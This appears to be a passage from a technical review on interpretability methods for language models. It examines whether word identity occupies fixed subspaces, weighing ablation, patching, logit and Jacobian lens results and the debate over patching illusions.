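| Intervention | New vector | What a change in the predictions suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v* | The model needs the information along *v* |
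| Patching | *x* + (*x*′·*v* − *x*·*v*)*v*, where *x*′ comes from another text | The value along *v* controls whatever differs between the two texts |
| Steering | *x* + *cv* | Later layers respond to changes along *v* |

If ablating a direction has no effect, the model may not use that direction, or it may have a second copy of the information. If ablation does have an effect, the cause may be that the resulting vector is unlike those the later layers normally receive. Mean-ablation reduces this risk by setting the component along the direction to its average over many texts instead of to zero.

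Patching tests a more specific prediction. If a subspace carries word identity, replacing its value at "bank" with the value from "shore" should make the model copy "shore" when it repeats the text. Steering is the weakest test of whether the model normally uses a direction, because the analyst chooses *c* and may choose a value that never occurs in ordinary text. For example, MW and JB added letter directions to GPT-J's embeddings and showed that the model can respond to those directions, but this doesn't establish that it relies on them when it spells.

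Ait Hou and Hwa deleted the LIS and compared the remaining activations with one another. They report no experiment in which the model predicts the next token from the changed activations. The 20-dimensional result therefore describes the geometry of the activations and does not show whether later layers depend on those directions. Ait Hou and Hwa write in their abstract that filtering out the effect of word form improves word-sense classification and knowledge editing, but the experiments behind this claim select neurons and do not delete the LIS, so they are not evidence that meaning survives its deletion.

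### Disabling neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa did intervene on the running model at the level of neurons. For 53 words, they mean-ablated groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 at the position of the target word, in all layers at once. They then measured the change in perplexity, or prediction error, on sentences with each sense:

| Neurons disabled | Specificity | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
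| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

Specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes. Its average for the two sense-selective groups is 6.6 times the value for sense-blind neurons, but most of this comes from sense B. Disabling random neurons changed the perplexity for sense A by 0.64, more than disabling the neurons selective for sense A did. Specificity ignores the sign, so random variation also pushes it above zero. The difference between 0.24 and 0.32 could easily be noise, and even 0.66 isn't far above the noise.

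Other measurements support the distinction between the groups. GPT-2 favoured words that fit the intended sense, such as "loan" or "river" for "bank", in 73% of cases. Disabling sense-selective neurons reduced this share by eight percentage points, while disabling sense-blind ones reduced it by less than one. In models with up to 345 million parameters, disabling sense-selective neurons also changed the output distribution three to five times as much as disabling either of the other groups, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12–13 billion. Ait Hou and Hwa acknowledge that all these effects are small in absolute terms, as they expected from disabling so few neurons.

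These experiments mainly test whether the model uses meaning. If the model used a neuron to recognise "bank" in either sense, disabling that neuron should harm predictions equally for both senses, giving a specificity of zero. The average change in perplexity is more relevant to word form. Disabling sense-blind neurons raises perplexity by only 0.05 on average, so there is no sign that the model's predictions depend on this group.

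This result could mean that the model doesn't use its code for word form, but it fits a redundant code equally well. Probes could detect word form about equally well in every group of neurons, so disabling 142 neurons would leave the word readable from thousands of others. Many sense-blind neurons may also respond similarly to most words, in which case replacing their activations with the average changes little.

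Disabling larger and larger groups of neurons would help separate these explanations. If the code is redundant, predictions should get much worse once few copies are left. The results would need to be compared with those from disabling random groups of the same size, since any model fails after losing enough neurons.

### Word-sense classifiers and knowledge edits

Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether the distinction between neurons is useful in practice. Their word-sense classifier scored 89.8% with GPT-2's most selective neurons and 83.6% with sense-blind ones. The gap was somewhat smaller in Pythia-1B (89.3% and 84.6%). But the classifier is separate from the model, so its accuracy shows which neurons contain information about sense, not which ones the model uses. Selective neurons also scored only 1.5 points higher than all of GPT-2's neurons together, and that gain may come from having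 fewer weights to fit.

The knowledge edits do change the model. ROME, a widely used editing method, adjusts *W*<sub>out</sub> in one layer so that a chosen subject produces a new output. Ait Hou and Hwa used it to change a prediction for one sense of a word and measured how well the other sense was preserved. Ordinary edits had a selectivity of 0.519, compared with 0.540 for edits restricted to sense-selective neurons. The difference is only 0.021, though one this consistent would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.002). Edits restricted to sense-blind neurons scored 0.512, which is 0.007 below ordinary edits. If those neurons were the main route by which edits spread between senses, one would expect a larger drop.

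### Disabling the heads that copy words

The strongest evidence that models use word identity comes from ablating attention heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* ranks heads separately by how much they contribute to copying tokens and to copying whole concepts, then mean-ablates the top heads in each ranking. It tests the models on prompts that contain a list of ten words and a second list that stops before its last word. The second list might repeat the words, translate them into English, or give their synonyms. Each task has 1,024 prompts.

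In Llama-2-7b, the two kinds of ablation had nearly opposite effects:

| Task | Token-copying heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

General damage to the model can't easily explain this pattern, because each ablation disrupts a task that the other leaves intact. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can copy them token by token or by meaning.

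The team also disabled 32 token-copying heads, about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b, and asked the models to repeat whole sentences. Given a sentence that began "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", Llama-2-7b wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote a one-line version that does the same thing. The team doesn't report how often paraphrases of this quality occur.

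The separation is less clear in other models. Disabling concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also harmed the copying of nonsense tokens, while disabling token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9b also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Pythia's paraphrases were poor with 32 heads disabled but better with 16. The team suggests that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on far less data. Even in Llama-2-7b, the separation was weaker for single-token words.

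A model can copy nonsense tokens only if it uses their exact identity, so these results are good evidence that token identity matters, but much weaker evidence that it occupies a particular subspace. At 128 dimensions per head, 32 heads could together read the whole residual stream. Disabling them blocks all the information they carry, whichever directions it came from.

The 256 directions in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* would be a more specific target for deletion. The paper tests them only through arithmetic on extracted vectors. Deleting them only from the input to the token-copying heads would show whether those heads need this subspace. The result would apply only to copying from earlier positions, since the model may use other directions to predict what follows the current word.

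### How a patch can mislead

Even a successful patch may not identify a subspace that the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden numbers and then computes its output from them:

hidden numbers: (*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub>) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *h*<sub>2</sub> + 1 × *h*<sub>3</sub> = *x*

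The input reaches the output through *h*<sub>3</sub>. *h*<sub>1</sub> is disconnected, because changing it has no effect on the output. *h*<sub>2</sub> is dormant, because it is always zero but any other value would change the output.

The direction *v* = (0.71, 0.71, 0) mixes the disconnected number with the dormant one. For an input of 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1). Patching along *v* with the value from an input of 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch used the difference between the inputs in *h*<sub>1</sub> to change *h*<sub>2</sub>, a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

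The same direction would also pass the other common tests. A linear probe can recover the input from it perfectly, because the dot product of the hidden numbers with *v* is 0.71*x*. Deleting *v* when the input is 1 leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The output is also zero for every other input, so the network appears to depend on *v*, even though *h*<sub>3</sub> still holds the input.

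Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model completes a sentence about John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's predictions in a desired way. Here, the patch was meant to reverse the model's information about which name came first. They trained one direction in a layer's MLP activations and another in the residual stream, then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100% of that preference, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

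| Location | Direction found by DAS | Same direction, disconnected part removed | All activations at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that *W*<sub>out</sub> maps to zero. Patching the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the correct answer. After Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS could find an even more effective direction. Subspaces of 100 dimensions had the same problem, so the larger size of the LIS would not prevent it.

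The residual stream is less vulnerable because every update to a position has to pass through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP. No direction in the stream was disconnected from all later components, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three important heads can't read, and the effect barely changed.

Knowledge edits can mislead in a similar way. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits to GPT-2 XL with changes along single directions, and found that the changes almost completely stopped working without the disconnected part of each direction. They argue that an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. By the same reasoning, a successful edit to a group of neurons is weak evidence that the model normally uses them for a particular word.

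### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They regard these results as ordinary facts about how networks distribute information. Activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a correct explanation may include a disconnected part.

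They show this with the same small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) picks out *h*<sub>3</sub>, the number that carries the input. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

The misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) does better in the same calculation, keeping 40% of its effect. Wu and colleagues use the remainder without rescaling it, but the patching formula requires a direction of length one. With rescaling, the two remainders become identical, and patching along either gives the full output of 5. The test therefore cannot detect the misleading direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the roles in their example are artificial, because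 rotating the hidden numbers would turn the misleading direction into the genuine one.

This weakens the toy example more than the GPT-2 result. With 768 outputs instead of one, different directions can leave very different remainders, and the whole-MLP patch fails no matter how one splits a direction into parts. The MLP could still contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible in so many layers.

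The MLP patch substantially weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct name, though usually not enough to change its answer. GPT-2 initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and the patch removed 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, leaving odds of roughly 6.5 to 1. Wu and colleagues also question whether there was much of an effect to explain. The patched model chose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a large percentage change in preference can be trivial if the model was nearly undecided, but GPT-2 strongly favoured the correct name before the patch.

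Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may just force one particular answer. Wu and colleagues call for training on many examples and testing on others. Makelov and colleagues had done this for the John and Mary task, testing on new names and sentence templates.

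The two groups agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' patch changed the answer in about 70% of cases. Their dispute matters more for the LIS, which lies in MLP activations. If a patch there succeeded, researchers would still need to check the disconnected part and patch the whole layer to support the result.

### What a test of word identity needs

A convincing test would delete or patch a proposed subspace, let the model continue, and compare the results with several controls.

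The most basic control is to delete a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the LIS, but this is too lenient. PCA selects high-variance directions, so deleting the LIS probably removes far more of each vector than deleting 20 random directions does, and it could do more damage for that reason alone. A fair comparison would use random 20-dimensional subspaces drawn from the strongest principal components of ordinary activations and chosen to remove as much variance as the LIS does.

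Research on grammatical properties shows why random controls matter. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes a property from a model's vectors and measures the effect on word prediction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared several deletion methods. With iterative nullspace projection (INLP), deleting random directions harmed the model more than deleting the property in two of three cases. This didn't happen with LEACE or with mean projection, a simpler method based on class averages.

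The 2025 paper also gave the deleted property back to the model as an explicit label. Performance recovered better after LEACE or mean projection than after INLP, which suggests that INLP had destroyed more unrelated information. For word identity, one could give the model a separate code for each word after the deletion. If predictions recovered, the loss of word identity probably caused the damage.

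The test should also use words other than the 62 used to find the LIS, since the subspace may partly reflect those particular words. Testing the same words in new sentences wouldn't solve this problem.

Finally, the deletion should leave meaning intact. The word lists from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* would work well here, because copying nonsense tokens requires exact identity while translation depends mainly on meaning. After deleting the 256 token directions from Llama-2-7b, for example, there are four possible outcomes:

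| Copying nonsense tokens | Translation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Survives | The model uses the subspace for token identity |
| Fails | Fails | The subspace also carries meaning, or the deletion caused general damage |
| Survives | Fails | The subspace mainly carries meaning |
| Survives | Survives | The model doesn't use the subspace, or it has another copy |

The variance-matched random subspaces would help to identify general damage in the second case. In the last case, the next step would be to train a new probe on what remains, delete the directions it finds, and repeat the copying task. If copying then failed but still succeeded in the random controls, the model probably had a second copy of the token.

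## Whether word directions stay fixed across contexts, and which word they name

Deleting a subspace applies the same projection to every sentence, so it can remove word identity only if the model encodes word identity along the same directions in every context. Testing this is complicated because a vector in a decoder-only model can hold information about two words. At "bank" in "The bank approved the loan", the vector encodes the word just read, and the remaining layers turn it into a prediction of the next word, such as "approved". The directions could stay fixed for one of these words but change with context for the other.

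### What the logit lens returns

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate vector of the residual stream, skipping the remaining layers. Each token therefore has the same direction, its row in the unembedding matrix, in every layer and text.

At the embedding layer, the word the lens returns depends on whether the model is tied, meaning that it uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings. In a tied model, the lens compares the embedding of "bank" with every embedding, including its own, so it usually returns "bank". In untied models, *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's embedding and unembedding are largely orthogonal, so the input word is not favored as the best match.

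Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, compared SmolLM3-3B, which is tied, with OLMo3-7B, which is untied. At the embedding layer, the logit lens returned the input token at most positions in SmolLM3-3B and almost never in OLMo3-7B. A lookup in the embedding matrix would still find the input word in OLMo3's vectors. The logit lens misses it because it uses the wrong directions for that word.

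In some models, the input word stays readable through many more layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half the layers. Because the lens uses fixed directions, this is some evidence that the same direction can identify the word just read across many texts and layers.

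In a tied model, a high score for "bank" is ambiguous because the same direction represents "bank" both as the word just read and as the predicted next word. Tying also doesn't bring the early layers closer to the final prediction. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) applied a tuned lens, which adds a trained linear correction for each layer, to tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the lens's readings differed from the final prediction by about 9.2 bits in the tied version and 7.0 bits in the untied one.

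### Directions for the predicted word

Gu and colleagues calculated which directions the model itself responds to. Suppose one changes the vector at a single position very slightly and leaves the vectors at earlier positions alone. The remaining layers turn this into a change in the output score of every token. The direction that raises the score of token *v* fastest, relative to the average score, is

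*b*(*v*) = *J*<sup>T</sup>(*w*<sub>*v*</sub> − *w̄*)

Here *w*<sub>*v*</sub> is the token's row in the unembedding matrix, *w̄* is the average row, and *J* contains the derivatives of the final normalised vector with respect to the current vector. Gu and colleagues call *b*(*v*) the lexical readout of *v*. The readout changes with the context because *J* depends on how the remaining layers attend to the preceding text and how their nonlinear functions respond to the current vector.

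To measure how much a token's direction changes across contexts, they took its readouts at positions in different texts and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. This average, the coherence *κ*, is 1 if the direction never changes and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Coherence limits how well any fixed direction can do. Let *r* be a fixed direction of length one, and let *b̄* be the average of *m* readouts *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>*m*</sub>, each of length one. The average cosine between *r* and the readouts is

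(1/*m*) Σ *r*·*b*<sub>*i*</sub> = *r*·*b̄* ≤ ‖*b̄*‖

because a dot product with a vector of length one can't exceed the length of the other vector. The squared length of *b̄* is the average dot product over all pairs of readouts, including each readout paired with itself:

‖*b̄*‖<sup>2</sup> = 1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*)*κ*

With many texts, 1/*m* becomes negligible, so the average cosine can't exceed √*κ*. A fixed direction that points along *b̄* reaches this limit.

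For example, suppose each readout has a shared part of length 0.3 and a private part of length 0.95, with the private part at right angles to the shared part and to every other private part. The cosine between two readouts is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the cosine between each readout and the shared direction is the square root of that, 0.3.

The real figures are similar. At mid-depth, √*κ* is 0.30 in SmolLM3 and 0.35 in OLMo3, so the coherence *κ* is about 0.09 and 0.12. A cosine of 0.35 is an angle of about 70 degrees. In OLMo3, the logit lens's directions were on average 75 degrees from the readouts after layer 16 of 32, and still at least 41 degrees away four layers before the output. The limit also applies to trained probes that use one direction per token.

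The coherence is low, but well above the near-zero value that unrelated directions would give in a space with thousands of dimensions. The readout for a predicted word therefore shares some direction across contexts, but most of it is specific to the context.

The gap between the middle layers and the output develops during training. At the earliest checkpoints, middle-layer readouts were much closer to last-layer readouts than in the finished models.

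### Reading a vector in its context

Instead of using fixed directions, Gu and colleagues pass the vector through the model's remaining layers with simplified attention. Their order-0 method replaces each attention output with a typical one, predicted by regression from the attention's input. Order 1 lets the vector attend to the preceding text, whose vectors have gone through the order-0 method. Higher orders restore more of the attention until the computation matches the full model's.

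At mid-depth, the order-1 directions have an average cosine of 0.97 with the true readouts in both models. Gu and colleagues also compared how well each method predicts the model's output, and how often a push along its direction makes the second most likely token overtake the first. These are averages over layers, with SmolLM3 first and OLMo3 second:

| Method | Divergence from output (nats) | Same top token | Predictions changed |
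|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 29.06 / 5.66 | 4% / 15% | 69% / 81% |
| Jacobian lens | 7.51 / 6.19 | 14% / 13% | 78% / 79% |
| Order 0 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 64% / 64% | – |
| Order 1 | 0.16 / 0.15 | 86% / 86% | 92% / 94% |

The success of order 1 is not very surprising, since it performs most of the computation that the lenses omit. Order 0 is more informative because it comes far closer to the output than the lenses do, even though it also uses nothing from the preceding text beyond what is already encoded in the vector. Much of the lenses' error therefore comes from replacing several nonlinear layers with a single matrix.

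The last column shows that a direction with a low cosine can still change many predictions. The true readouts changed 95% and 97% of the predictions, so the lenses' fixed directions achieved more than two thirds of the possible effect. A push along a fixed direction can succeed if it has a large enough component along the readout, even if most of the push is in other directions.

### Large variation with little effect on the next word

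The lexical readouts also lie almost entirely outside the directions in which the vectors vary most. Gu and colleagues took the top 64 principal components of a layer's vectors, or of the vectors nearest to a given one, and measured how much of a readout's squared length lay in the span of those components. The share was at most a few times what a random direction would have.

They then replaced the vector at one position with a real vector from another position and measured the change in the output. The cosine distance between the two vectors had rank correlations of only 0.27 and 0.28 with the size of this change. The difference between their order-1 readings had correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 with it.

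This is a reason to be cautious about the LIS, which Ait Hou and Hwa find using principal components and evaluate using cosine similarity. Both methods could pick out variation that hardly affects the next prediction. But the LIS lies in MLP activations, while Gu and colleagues studied the residual stream.

The readouts also describe only the output at the same position. An attention head at a later position could copy "bank" from directions that barely affect the prediction of the next word. High-variance directions could therefore matter for word identity even if they contribute little to that prediction.

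### The Jacobian lens and J-space

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian lens approximates the remaining layers, which the logit lens skips, with their average derivative over many texts. This average includes effects on later positions as well as the current one. Multiplying the transpose of this average by a word's unembedding vector gives the word's J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) describes this vector as the direction that most increases the model's tendency to generate the word at that position or later.

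The lens can therefore name a third kind of word, which the model has not just read and is not about to write. *Silent Alarm* (2026) treats the lens's readings as content that the model could put into words later, not as next-token predictions. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, give an example from Qwen3.6-27B. When the model was given the start of a statement about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens recovered "Italy" 39 layers before the output, although the prompt never names the country.

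At that distance, derivatives from different texts largely differ, and the averaged matrix matched the model's top token in only 2% of cases. Wang and Reid conclude that a small set of semantic directions stays consistent across prompts and remains after averaging. This is compatible with the low coherence Gu and colleagues found, because they measured the similarity of whole readouts, and readouts that differ overall can still share a small part that carries a recognisable concept.

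Murphy and Brostow found evidence that the averaged directions have a meaningful structure by comparing the arrangement of 1,456 words' J-lens vectors in 23 language models from five families. Late in the network, the average similarity between models from different families was 0.78 on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. This shows that the models relate words to one another in similar ways, but the comparison does not measure how much each direction varies between contexts.

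"J-space" has several meanings. Gurnee and colleagues define it as the set of sparse combinations of J-lens vectors with no negative weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that without this restriction, the vectors could span the whole residual stream, because there are more of them than dimensions. Murphy and Brostow use the term for the geometry of all the J-lens vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for the layers where the lens works best, roughly 38–92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

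Under the original definition, J-space isn't a linear subspace, because adding two sparse combinations can give one that is no longer sparse, and negating a combination makes its weights negative. An analyst can remove the J-space part of one vector, but no single projection removes it from all vectors.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the best 16 J-lens vectors captured a median of only 6–7% of the variance of the concept vectors that Gurnee and colleagues examined. Yet swapping J-lens vectors succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. This supports the view that a small component can strongly affect behavior. But the experiments used proprietary models, and the paper identified no replication of them.

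Results on open models are more mixed. Wang and Reid reran the wider set of experiments on Qwen3.6-27B and two models that reuse their layers, and found similar steerable content in all three. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether J-space encodes which entity fills which role in a sentence. Probes generally did better on random subspaces of the same size than on J-space, so these word-like directions may encode which concepts are present without encoding how they relate.

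### Why averaging favours some words

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain which directions survive the averaging. For an input direction *u* of length one and the averaged matrix *J̄*,

‖*J̄u*‖ = magnitude × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

Magnitude is the average size of the effect that a small change along *u* has on the output. The two consistency factors run from 0 to 1 and fall when effects at different positions, or in different texts, point in different directions and cancel.

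The lens therefore selects for directions that behave alike in different contexts. Its success shows that such directions exist but can't show that they are typical. In small transformers trained on artificial sequences, Ostrow and colleagues varied these three factors separately, and the lens ranked the hidden variables largely as the formula predicts.

The formula also suggests that the Jacobian lens is poorly suited to finding the word just read. That word changes with every token, unlike a document's topic, which affects many later positions in a similar way. Ostrow and colleagues propose a modified lens for quickly changing information such as syntax, but they tested it only on their artificial task. The word "bank" may have a stable direction even if the ordinary lens fails to return it at the token "bank".

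*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) justifies the lens differently. If a layer's vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the averaged matrix gives the best linear prediction of the final vector. Ostrow and colleagues object that real vectors are far from Gaussian because a few of their values are extremely large. Li and Subramani's measurements support this objection, since they found that a few coordinates dominate the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5.

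### Do linear components force fixed subspaces?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer architecture requires fixed subspaces. Attention heads copy information with a linear map, and the unembedding matrix is also linear. The researchers claim that any feature the model reads through such a linear component must lie in the same subspace in every context.

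Their theorem assumes that layers add to the residual stream and use the same weights at every position. It also assumes that the feature appears in more than one context, and that a single set of weights can read it in all of them. The proof combines these weights with the linear component to get one direction *w*. If two vectors *x* and *y* have the same value of the feature, then *w*·*x* = *w*·*y*, so their difference is perpendicular to *w*.

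That step is correct, but the theorem assumes the fixed direction *w*, so it does not show that a feature must be readable with the same weights in every context.

The next step of the proof is weaker. It splits each vector into a relevant part and an irrelevant part at right angles to *w*, but this split is not unique, contrary to the proof's claim. For example, if *w* = (1, 0, 0) and the vector is (3, 0, 2), the relevant part could be (3, 0, 0), leaving (0, 0, 2), or (3, 0, 1), leaving (0, 0, 1). Requiring the relevant part to lie along *w* makes the split unique, but the subspace is then only the line along *w*, and deleting it would leave any second copy of the feature in place.

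How far the argument applies to word identity depends on the word and the layer. At the last layer, the unembedding matrix provides fixed directions for the predicted word, as Gu and colleagues also say. In the middle layers, the assumption of a linear readout doesn't hold, because the prediction still has to pass through nonlinear feed-forward blocks.

A model with a nonlinear readout can learn a linear code but doesn't have to. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular division with a nonlinear output network instead of an unembedding matrix. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the vectors fed to the output network reached only about 20%. In other training runs, the vectors developed a structure that linear probes could read.

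For the word just read, the argument applies best to heads that copy tokens, since each head reads the same directions in every text, though different heads may read different directions. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that affect where a head attends. The model needs these features to find an earlier occurrence of a word.

The theorem also does not imply that the subspace is small. Saurez and colleagues' limit for a feature with *K* possible values is *K* − 1 dimensions, so a whole vocabulary could require the entire residual stream, as with linear erasure.

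Their main experiments concern meaning rather than word identity. They compared the output of attention heads for a class name, such as "France", with the output for descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In LLaMA3-8B, between 86% and 98% of heads, depending on the task, gave more similar outputs for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. Because the matching pairs share a meaning but not a word, this result can't show that "bank" has a fixed direction across its senses.

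### A separate test for the word just read

The limit of 0.30 to 0.35 applies to words the model might predict next, so it does not rule out a fixed subspace for the word just read. The word just read starts from the same embedding in every text, apart from any position vector, whereas a predicted word has no fixed starting point at the position where the model predicts it.

Linear probes offer partial evidence that word directions stay fixed. Li and Subramani's probes use one direction per lemma in each layer, and in the larger models they still identified most English lemmas in the last layer. A single direction per lemma can therefore identify it in many contexts. But using a separate probe for each layer can hide changes in direction between layers, and the token lens relies on these changes being small.

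A stricter test would be to estimate a subspace from words in one kind of text, such as news, and try to use it to identify the same words in another, such as dialogue. The next step would be to apply the subspace to other layers without refitting. For the LIS, this would again require mapping the directions into the residual stream first.

One could test whether the model itself uses fixed directions by adapting Gu and colleagues' coherence measure. Each prompt would require the model to repeat "bank" later, and the measure would compare across prompts which small change at the original "bank" most increases the probability of that repetition. A coherence near 1 across many texts would mean the model reads the word along nearly the same direction each time. A value near 0.1 would mean the directions for the word just read depend on context about as much as those for predicted words do.
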